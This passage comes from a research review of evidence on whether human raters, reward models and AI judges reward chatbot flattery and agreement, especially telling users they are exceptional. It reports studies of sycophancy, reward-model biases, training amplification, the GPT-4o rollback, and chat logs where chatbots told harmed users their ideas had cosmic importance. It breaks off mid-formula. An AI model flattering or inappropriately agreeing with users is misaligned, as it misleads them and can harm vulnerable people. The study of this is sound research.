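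Specific requests predicted ratings better than survey answers did. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. If compliments work the same way, a user who writes "please stop telling me how insightful I am" probably means it, but a high score for honesty on a survey is a poor predictor of how they will vote.

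Chen and colleagues also tried to predict individual participants' choices. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, but a median of six conversations each was too little data to estimate those weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11. Developers would therefore struggle to tell from a handful of votes which users have low self-views and might prefer not to be flattered. Raters also may not be so divided over flattery. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that raters differed much more over lists and prose than over answers that focused on emotions and empathy, although such a focus is not the same as praise.

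### A general preference or a local one?

These findings could mean that people have a weak general preference for validation, which appears wherever researchers look for it. Alternatively, the preference may appear only in some settings, depending on who is rating, the topic and the instructions.

The averages support the general reading. The margin for agreement is positive in all three datasets with all three graders, *ELEPHANT* found the same direction in four datasets, and matching the user's beliefs was a strong predictor of preference in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues. These results are not fully independent, because several of the analyses share datasets and all use language models as graders. Still, a preference that appeared only by chance or in one unusual part of the data would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

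Some of the average preference may have little to do with validation. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that answers which deflected the question or expressed uncertainty often lost, and that direct advice did better than clarifying questions. The grader's scale scores a clarifying question lower than any kind of validation, so a crowdworker who was only annoyed at not getting an answer would look like someone who wanted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be the more capable one. Community Alignment avoids this problem because a single model wrote all four answers, and the preference nearly disappears there.

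Bhattacharjee and colleagues favour the local reading, and the evidence on agreement mostly supports them. A general preference for agreement should not vary from +23.4 points in one dataset to −2.3 in another for the same kind of claim. Preferences about tone also vary, with Chatbot Arena voters liking informality and PRISM participants disliking it. Reddit users, who vote on replies to other people's posts, prefer answers that take a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment prefer answers without one. This is consistent with onlookers being harder to charm than the person addressed, although Reddit's own habits and sense of humour could also explain it.

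It is much harder to say which local condition matters, because Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena differ in their instructions, their topics and the way the answers were produced. Language does not explain the weak result in Community Alignment, since the margin was only +0.7 points among English conversations. Nor does the difference between users and third parties, since raters in both datasets began the conversations themselves. Raters in Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, which may have made them more reflective than visitors to a public website. This would agree with the experiments in which people who had time to think were less drawn to praise, but no dataset here varies the instructions while keeping the answers the same.

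On the local reading, figures for other behaviours, such as the 59 per cent for agreement and the 64 per cent for a very positive tone, may not apply to claims that the user is exceptional. The few results on users' beliefs about themselves tend in the opposite direction. A developer predicting how raters would treat "Very few people ever see this about themselves" could defend a guess above or below 50 per cent.

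## Do reward models and AI judges favour flattery more than people do?

During training, a reward model that has learned from human choices, or an AI judge that replaces human raters altogether, usually scores the chatbot's answers. Either could favour flattery more or less than people do. Most of the evidence concerns agreement and validation, sometimes mixed with praise, and none of it isolates claims that the user is exceptional.

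### People and models judging the same answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each one, then rewrote its answer to agree more with the user. It then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both rewrites.

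Three people from the survey site Prolific judged each pair, and the majority decided. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 usable pairs. The researchers also tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They asked the AI judges which response was better, without giving them a rubric.

For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the sycophantic answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. With N pairs, the two measures are

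skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model picks the sycophantic answer, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them about every pair. For example, if people choose the sycophantic answer in the first 50 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in the last 50, both have a skew of 50 per cent, but the model's miscalibration is 100 per cent.

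People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. With 85 pairs, the standard error of the human figure is about 5 points, so chance could easily explain the small gap between people and reward models, but the gap between people and AI judges is much too large for that.

The reward models' miscalibration was 40.6 per cent even though their skew was nearly right, but the human majority was a poor target. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among the three raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. The average for these pairs was 74.1 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent expected from three people tossing coins. Either most raters had no real preference, or those who liked the agreeable answers cancelled out those who disliked them. In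 both cases the majority on a given pair depended largely on which three people saw it, and no model could have predicted it well.

These raters were also third parties judging answers to questions nobody had asked, and users might like agreeable answers more. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed their own conflicts. Their preference for validation corresponds to roughly a 59 per cent chance that a random rating of the validating chatbot is higher than a random rating of the other one. This is well below the AI judges' 75 to 85 per cent, though the two designs are very different.

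The instructions for rewriting the answers told GPT-4o to be more agreeable without overdoing it, for example by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. They did not ask for praise, but the sample answer about exercise also calls the user's question insightful, so it is unclear whether the judges liked the agreement, the mirrored language, the compliment or all three. Calling a question insightful is also weaker praise than telling the user that few people would have thought to ask it.

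### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Questions with known answers give a cleaner test of agreement with the user, because they don't need a human majority to decide which answer is better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They kept only the questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested no answer. Then they added the user's answer to the message. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the user's answer.

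| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Fein and colleagues conclude that all five models are sycophantic, but the last column is a reason for some caution about how much. Each model had already ranked these right answers first, so a correct suggestion from the user should have left it at 100 per cent. DeBERTa, an older model, dropped the right answer 40 per cent of the time after a correct suggestion. Sycophancy can't explain that, so the extra text may simply have disrupted its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of sycophancy, because it almost never dropped the right answer when the user was right but did so more than half the time when the user was wrong.

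Shapira and colleagues found similarly mixed results with longer answers. For each message containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score for most messages, but the endorsing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

Neither test included praise, and reward models may be worse at penalising it. A reward model that can do arithmetic can mark down an answer that accepts the user's wrong sum, but it has no comparable way to check praise such as "Very few people ever see this about themselves" from a single conversation.

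### Searching for biases without a list

Researchers who test for sycophancy choose in advance what to look for, but an open-ended search could reveal whether reward models favour compliments without testing for that specifically. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran such a search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, using Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model from the same family as three of those in the table.

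Their program shows a language model several scored answers to the same message and asks which features might explain the differences in score. Other language models rewrite answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The program keeps features that raise the reward but that an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavourably. It then generates and tests variations on these features for several rounds.

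Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate biases, ten of which were statistically significant on new messages. Some were strange. On political questions, for example, the reward model often scored an answer higher when it had extra spaces between its words, which no human rater is likely to have wanted.

The candidate closest to praise came from conversations in which users wanted the chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory. The answer would affirm that "maintaining vigilance and awareness demonstrates responsible skepticism". This compliments the user's character and perhaps hints that other people are less vigilant. About a third of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled for this topic already did something similar, so a chatbot in training would have plenty of examples to learn from.

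The search found no bias in answers to users who asked for a critique of their own writing, where one might most expect flattery. This is weak evidence that none exists. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve each answer's style and tone, which makes it hard to add a warm compliment. The search also discards any feature that the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favours as much as the reward model does. If this judge favours agreeable answers as older judges did, the search would have discarded flattery.

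He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. To check an explanation, they added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, recurring explanations included a preference for a "friendly, validating, or engaged" conversational style and a preference for plain answers without embellishment. These preferences conflict, so a compliment could raise or lower an answer's score.

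The explanations are also unreliable. Even with the best version of the explainer, only about 45 per cent of the explanations for this reward model passed both checks. He and colleagues list six behaviours that might earn reward without making an answer better, including padding, a polished style and restating the user's circumstances or feelings. Praise is not on the list, but the list comes from only 50 pairs of answers. If few of those answers complimented the user, the method had little chance of finding a preference for compliments.

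### Rubrics that ask for support

Developers usually give an AI judge written instructions, and those instructions can introduce a bias that no human rater had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined how this might happen by accident. They took 3,602 values, such as empathy and mentorship, that an earlier project had identified in real conversations with AI, and searched for ones that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. They selected 20 and, without mentioning sycophancy, asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each.

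Several of the judge's rubrics rewarded agreement with the user under the name of a pleasant-sounding value. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a message, the judge scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely. For comparison, they also trained copies on 20 rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value, and on one neutral rubric. After 1,000 steps, they tested how often each version agreed with users when it should have objected.

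| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises its opposite | 36.93% |

The value rubrics and their opposites differed by 2.95 points on average, and the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

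A developer is more likely to switch to a supportive rubric from a neutral one than from an unsupportive one, and the average effect of switching from neutral to supportive was only about 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the values because they seemed likely to show an effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. They used one small model and one training method, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of the effect on sycophancy in real chatbots.

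The experiment shows how sycophancy can enter training without any human preference for it. It is unclear whether the same could happen with claims that a user is unique. A judge given the supportiveness rubric might well reward "Very few people ever see this about themselves", but the test would have missed unprompted compliments, as would the same researchers' analysis of preference data.

An AI judge may favour sycophancy even when its instructions discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from scores on a written rubric, with weights chosen to match an AI judge's preferences. The judge, Google's open model Gemma, followed Anthropic's constitution describing how Claude should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive.

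The researchers also had models evaluate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it, and the reward model built on Gemma's preferences was sensitive to the user's opinion. This is closer to flattery than agreement about facts is, because people often ask chatbots to assess their own writing. Overrating a poem to please its author is unwarranted praise, even if it doesn't compare the author with other poets.

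### How training amplifies a small preference

Training can amplify a small preference because of the usual objective, which rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalises it for changing too much:

average score − penalty × KL(chatbot after training, chatbot before training)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if every answer is as likely as it was before training, and it grows as the probabilities move away from their original values. The strength of the penalty is 1/β, so the β of 10 in the earlier examples corresponds to a strength of 0.1. Some papers use β for the strength instead.

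The solution is the idealised training described earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score / penalty) and then rescales. Now take two answers that are identical except that one of them says the user is exceptional and scores g higher. The rescaling affects both equally, so it cancels out of their odds:

odds of the claim after training = odds before training × exp(g / penalty)

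Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a share w of raters choose the answer with the claim, the reward gap is g = ln(w / (1 − w)). Training therefore multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving that answer by the raters' odds of choosing it, raised to the power 1/penalty. If the penalty is 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power.

Suppose 53 per cent of raters choose the answer with the claim. The odds are then 53 to 47, or about 1.13, and g is 0.12. The tenth power of these odds is about 3.3 and the twentieth is about 11. If 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers contained such a claim before training, about 6 per cent would after training with a penalty of 0.1, and about 18 per cent with a penalty of 0.05. The table gives the results for other win rates, also starting from 2 per cent.

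| Raters who choose the claim | Score gap g | Frequency after training, penalty 0.1 | Frequency after training, penalty 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47% | −0.12 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 3% | 4% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 6% | 18% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 13% | 53% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 99% |

A small study could hardly distinguish raters who choose the claim 47 per cent of the time from raters who choose it 53 per cent. A developer would need roughly 1,100 comparisons for 53 per cent to be two standard errors above 50. Yet with a penalty of 0.05, training on the first group's choices would nearly eliminate the claim, while training on the second group's would put it in almost a fifth of answers.

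The calculation assumes that the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a developer doubles every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the effect on training is the same as halving the penalty. The calculation also assumes that the claim adds the same amount to the score of every answer, and that answers with the claim don't tend to differ in other ways that affect the score. It describes the best possible chatbot under the objective, which real training only approximates.

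Shapira and colleagues give a condition that does not need a constant gap. For a given message, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when

average of exp(β × score) for answers with the behaviour > average of exp(β × score) for answers without it

Both averages are over the answers the chatbot might have given before training. If β is small, the condition depends on which group has the higher average score. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers in each group count for more, and the result can reverse.

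Suppose every answer without a uniqueness claim scores 0. Of every ten answers with a claim, nine sound overdone and score −0.2, while one is better phrased and scores +0.5, so the average is −0.13. With β at 1, training makes claims slightly rarer, from 2 per cent of answers to 1.8. With β at 10, training raises their share to 23 per cent, and nearly all of them use the better phrasing. A developer who tested a typical claim would find that raters disliked it, and might expect training to remove such claims.

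The average score seems to be a good guide, at least for agreement. Shapira and colleagues pushed towards high reward in another way, by having a chatbot write several answers to each message and return the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with false beliefs became more common on messages where agreeing had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

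The size of the change is harder to predict than its direction. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the odds of inappropriate agreement were only about 1.13 times as high with the value rubrics as with their opposites. The formula gives the same ratio if raters choose the sycophantic answer 53 per cent of the time and the penalty is 1, ten times the larger penalty in the table. The rubrics may have rewarded agreement only weakly across ordinary messages, or 1,000 steps may have been too few for the effect to develop.

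## How often do chatbots tell users they are exceptional?

Researchers have measured how often chatbots overpraise users and, in a separate study of a small group of users who came to harm, how often chatbots told them their ideas had historic or cosmic importance. Ordinary uniqueness claims, such as "Very few people ever see this about themselves", fall between these two kinds of praise. Neither study counted them separately, so both give only a rough idea of how common they are.

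### Scoring excessive praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues created a score called SyPr, which compares the praise in a reply with the praise the user has earned.

The researchers first have GPT-5.4 label each sentence of the reply as praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully"), of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), or as no praise. GPT-5.4 also rates the strength of each compliment, and the researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A plain "That's correct" counts as praise of the lowest strength. They then add up the strengths for each kind of praise to get the observed praise, P.

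The second step is to estimate how much praise the user deserved:

W = 3.22 / (1 + exp(1.34 − 4.23 × (V − E)))

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected of that user, on the same scales as before. V is 1 or 0 for an exam answer, and the score from an existing benchmark for a moral argument. Warranted praise increases as V rises above E, but is at most 3.22 for any one kind of praise.

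The third step is to calculate the excess, which is P − W, or zero if the reply contains less praise than the user deserved. SyPr is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three kinds of praise, with weights between 0.15 and 0.33. Two of the researchers labelled whether each of 1,000 replies contained excessive praise. They then fitted the weights and the constants in the formula to some of these labels, so that replies with excessive praise would score above 0.05 and the rest close to zero.

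Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the therapist's shallow moral argument from earlier "thoughtful and well-reasoned" and an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally". Both compliments are outcome praise. Suppose their strengths are 0.6 and 0.8, so P is 1.4, and the argument's quality is 0.4. The study estimates a therapist's expected score at 0.78, so V − E is −0.38, W is about 0.16 and the excess is about 1.24. This puts the reply far above the threshold whatever the weight.

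If a five-year-old with an expected score of 0.1 gave the same argument, W would rise to about 1.55 and the same reply would contain no excess. That seems right for "thoughtful and well-reasoned", because a child who argues like this has done well. But the second compliment compares the answer with what most people would say, and that comparison is still false when the speaker is five. SyPr measures whether praise suits the user, so it can miss a false claim of uniqueness when the user's expected score is low.

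SyPr measures excessive praise in general fairly well. In pairs of labelled replies kept aside for testing, one with excessive praise and one without, SyPr scored the one with excessive praise higher about 92 per cent of the time. Adding up the praise regardless of whether the user deserved it achieved 85 per cent, and asking GPT-5.4 for an overall verdict achieved 70 per cent. Against the labels of the two schoolteachers, who had no part in designing the score, SyPr achieved 84 per cent.

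### Rates by model and subject

The researchers ran four models on 13,200 combinations of user, message and prompt. In some messages, the user answered a question in school mathematics, chemistry or economics. In others, the user gave a moral argument or presented a meaningless statement, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", as profound.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise |
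| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |

The middle column includes replies that only told users they were right, so its figures are less alarming than they look. The last column doesn't show how much the rates vary by subject. On moral reasoning, SyPr found excessive praise in 67.7 per cent of DeepSeek's replies, 53.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 41.9 per cent of Claude's. Claude's rate was 1.3 per cent in economics and 0.3 per cent in chemistry.

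The scoring probably explains some of this gap. A correct exam answer always has a V of 1, so it warrants at least 0.67 of each kind of praise, even when a professor wrote it. A chatbot also has little reason to praise a wrong answer. A weak moral argument from an educated adult warrants almost no praise, so even a mild compliment can count as excessive. The researchers' own labels, which did not use the formula, show a smaller gap in the same direction.

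| Subject | GPT-5.4, human labels | Claude Sonnet 4.6, human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Supposedly profound statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Claude praised excessively about five times as often in moral reasoning as in chemistry according to these labels, and about 140 times as often according to SyPr. Claude's overall rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's by the labels (18.6 against 17.0 per cent) but slightly lower by SyPr, so it is uncertain which model praises excessively more often.

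These percentages don't measure how often chatbots give excessive praise in everyday use. Few people send chatbots random profound-sounding statements, and the template for those messages ("I came up with this statement which I think is profound") invites a compliment. Adding "What do you think?" to a message increased excessive praise in all four models, from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent for Qwen and from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent for Claude. So how often a user sees such praise will depend a lot on how often they ask for an opinion on their own ideas.

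Companies also test their own models. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes how it has evaluated and reduced sycophancy in Claude. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model than Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports mixed results compared with Claude Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing. That result is too broad to show whether flattery rose or fell. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its Claude app improved the model's handling of harm, so how much a model praises users may also depend on whether it has an app's instructions.

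### Praise for the answer

All four models mostly praised what the user had produced, and seldom the user's character or effort. The claim that most people would not reach the therapist's answer is typical in that it praises the answer, but it is also a uniqueness claim because it implies that the therapist thinks of things other people don't. A developer who searched replies only for phrases like "You're brilliant" would miss it.

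Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted praise by the quality it credits to the user. The most common category was insight, meaning depth, originality or sophistication, with examples such as "Most people would not think about it this way". Praise for insight was also the most often excessive, while praise for completing a task was usually proportionate. The insight category includes compliments that don't compare the user with other people, such as "This is a profound point", so its size doesn't show how often chatbots tell users they are unusual. Its percentages are also hard to interpret, because excessive insight praise reportedly reached 43 per cent of responses for one model, which is more than any model's overall rate of excessive praise.

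The models did not adjust their praise much to what users deserved. The researchers sorted the test cases into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. For GPT-5.4, with the three kinds of praise added together, the average warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but the amount the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. This matters more for uniqueness claims than for other compliments, because many people can make a good point, but a chatbot that tells nearly everyone "Few people would have seen that" is wrong about most of them.

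### Less agreement need not mean less praise

An earlier study by Vennemeyer and colleagues suggests that stopping a chatbot from endorsing false beliefs may not make it flatter users less. They recorded the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes answers with effusive praise, such as "You are fantastic", and answers without praise. They then subtracted the average for answers without praise from the average for answers with it. The result is a direction in the model's internal state, and adding more of it while the model writes should produce more praise. They used the same method to find a direction for agreeing with a user's wrong claims and another for agreeing with correct ones.

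Adding the praise direction to Llama 3.1 8B changed the rate of praise by 38.8 percentage points on average across the model's layers. The larger of the two changes in agreement averaged 7.9 points. In Qwen3 30B, the same test changed praise by 9.3 points and agreement by 0.4. Adding the direction for wrongful agreement to Qwen3 30B changed wrongful agreement by 16.6 points and the other behaviours by at most 1.0 on average.

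The researchers in this study inserted artificial praise into answers about arithmetic and simple facts, and did not distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. They tested agreement on more realistic conversations but had no comparable benchmark for praise. The results show that one can change praise and agreement separately, but not that ordinary training does so. If raters tend to reward answers that have both, training will increase both. Still, a low score on a test of agreement is poor evidence that a chatbot has stopped flattering its users. It is an open question whether claims that a user is unique have a separate direction from other praise.

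### Grand claims in harmful conversations

The most extravagant compliments appear in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users who reported harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, marked an average of 37.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages to each user as giving the user or their ideas historical, cosmic or spiritual importance.

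One of these messages told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Another user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often restated a user's point, affirmed it, then told the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. This pattern is very close to a uniqueness claim, but Moore and colleagues did not count how often chatbots followed it.

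The 37.5 per cent figure is probably much too high. Members of the research team checked Gemini's use of this code on 20 messages. Gemini had marked 13 of them, and a majority of the human judges agreed about only four of those 13. If the same share held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent, though with so few messages checked, anything from about 5 to 22 per cent is plausible. The human judges also found the code difficult to apply, and none of the four messages received all three of their votes. The broader code for praise, encouragement and emotional validation is more reliable. Gemini applied it to 65 per cent of chatbot messages, and the human judges confirmed 15 of the 18 they checked.

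Even an accurate rate would not apply to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues found participants through a survey about harm from chatbots and through a support organisation, and they left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who had used chatbots as heavily without harm. The rate would also mostly reflect one model, because 81 per cent of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o.

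Grand claims were also among the seven codes most strongly associated with longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted this model:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of conversation completed)

After a message with the code, the rest of the conversation tends to be exp(β₁) times as long as after a message without it at the same relative point. For expressions of romantic interest, the rest was more than twice as long.

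Telling people they are historically important may keep them talking, but the association could arise without any such effect because the model has no term for the individual user or the topic. For example, someone absorbed in a theory of everything is likely both to have long conversations and to say things that prompt grand replies. Longer conversations are also not the same as better ratings, and the logs contain no comparisons between answers.

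### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was also the model in the best-known case of a company withdrawing a chatbot for flattery. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

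OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it blamed "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies on too much attention to short-term feedback. Only the second, published on 2 May, mentions users' votes as a new reward signal. It also lists changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and notes that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The second account also explains how the update passed its tests. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their votes, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

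This is evidence that real users can prefer a more flattering chatbot, at least at first. It is weaker evidence that flattery was the reason, since the update changed other things too. User feedback, which was among the things OpenAI was monitoring that weekend, also helped expose the problem. People may enjoy a few flattering replies and tire of them within days, which would explain why OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

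OpenAI gave no figures for how much weight the votes had in training, how strongly users preferred the new model, or how often the model flattered anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether the votes were the main cause of the flattery or a minor one among several.

### Working back from replies to causes

As noted earlier, a chatbot can make uniqueness claims even if raters do not reward them. Suppose one makes such claims in 20 per cent of its replies. In the idealised training described earlier, with a penalty of 0.05, any of these histories would produce that rate:

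| Rate before preference training | Raters who choose the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 49% |

So the same chatbot could have learned from raters who slightly like these claims, don't care about them or slightly dislike them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing how the model behaved before preference training, which neither the SyPr results nor the chat logs include.

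The starting rate could be high because the model imitates what it has read. Human writing contains a lot of tactful feedback, and teachers and friends often call an ordinary idea insightful. The flattery could also come from the example answers used in the first step of post-training. At OpenAI, some of these answers come from existing models, and if those models flatter their users, a new model can learn to do the same before anyone rates its answers.

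The difference between moral reasoning and chemistry also has several possible causes. Imitation could explain it, because people give more compliments when there is no right answer to check. Human ratings could explain it too, since a rater can easily see that a sum is wrong but may not notice that praise for someone's insight is undeserved. AI judges could have the same effect if their rubrics reward supportive replies.

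Information about the user can also change a chatbot's replies without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, so the increase did not come simply from adding a profile or more text.

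These results are about agreement, and results for praise might differ. A profile gives a chatbot more to compliment, such as a user's job or an unusual hobby. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally. Ratings may still be partly responsible for such effects if training on them taught models to use any available information about a user to please that user.

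## How could the bias be measured directly?

None of the studies described so far gave raters pairs of answers that differed only in whether they called the user exceptional. The experiment proposed below would do this by combining published methods. Its example results are invented.

### Four versions of one answer

Participants would first list ten ways to cut food waste at home. The researchers would compare each list with lists from several hundred other people. They would then pick one idea from each list at random, choosing among ideas that many other people had for half the participants and among ideas that fewer than 2 per cent had for the other half. Each participant would send that idea to a chatbot and choose between two answers.

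With this design, researchers can check whether a uniqueness claim is warranted by counting, which they can't do with SyPr. Most lists of ten should contain both common and rare ideas, so the researchers would not be comparing inventive people with everyone else.

Suppose the idea is to keep older food at the front of the fridge. Every answer would give the same advice and contain one of these sentences, all 50 or 51 characters long:

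| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| No praise | "The idea is to put older food where you'll see it." |
| Specific praise | "It's clever to put older food where you'll see it." |
| Praise without comparison | "That is an excellent idea, a really brilliant one." |
| Uniqueness claim | "That is an idea very few people would come up with." |

The most important comparison is between the last two, because both flatter the user but only one compares them with other people. Specific praise is worth including because raters may like it more than either. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Ratings out of 100 rose by 4.9 points, allowing for length, for each extra point on a 10-point scale of how specific a chatbot's replies were. The rise for sycophancy was 2.3 points. So raters might prefer a uniqueness claim to no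 praise but still like it less than a compliment that mentions what the user said.

Third-party raters would judge the same pairs of answers, so that only the rater's relation to the message changes. The researchers could also ask half of each group which answer is better and the other half which they would rather receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that instructions like these help explain why preference datasets differ in how much they favor agreeing with the user.

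### Side effects of rewriting

Testing uniqueness claims in ordinary conversations would take thousands of edited answers, and researchers usually have a language model do the editing. But the model also makes changes they didn't ask for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they had asked it to change something else and leave the rest alone. A rater might then prefer the edited answer for its spelling.

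Their method, RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. If the original has no uniqueness claim, the model adds one, then removes it again. If the original has a claim, the model removes it, then puts it back. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

effect = R(claim added) − R(claim added, then removed)

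effect = R(claim removed, then put back) − R(claim removed)

R is the reward model's score. If the rewriting model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When the model rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

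RATE assumes that rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes a compliment. That could fail here, because a model might make the whole answer warmer when it adds one and cooler when it removes one. The comparison would then still combine the effect of the claim with the effect of warmth. RATE also assumes that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the claim is present.

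### Length, warmth and position

In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. "Very few people ever see this about themselves." has 47 characters. If the relationship is causal, adding any sentence of that length would make an answer beat the same answer without it about 55 per cent of the time. That effect could easily be larger than the one the experiment is meant to measure, so the versions should swap one sentence for another of equal length.

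Warmth is harder to match. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the strength of praise with best-worst scaling, in which people see several compliments at a time and pick the strongest and the weakest. Researchers could use the same technique to find a compliment that makes no comparison but is as strong and as warm as the uniqueness claim. They should also randomise which answer appears on the left.

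A separate group should then read the answers one at a time and say whether each one praises the user, compares them with others, and seems warm or useful. The original raters would judge this less reliably, because liking an answer affects how people see it. In *PRISM-X*, participants' preferred answer was also the one that felt most personalised in 79 per cent of trials. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic a chatbot seems, but tested it only on people who read other people's conversations.

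### What the regression would estimate

For pairs in which one answer has the uniqueness claim and the other has equally strong praise without a comparison, the researchers could fit this logistic regression:

log odds of choosing the left answer = p + D × (b₀ + b₁W + b₂O + b₃WO)

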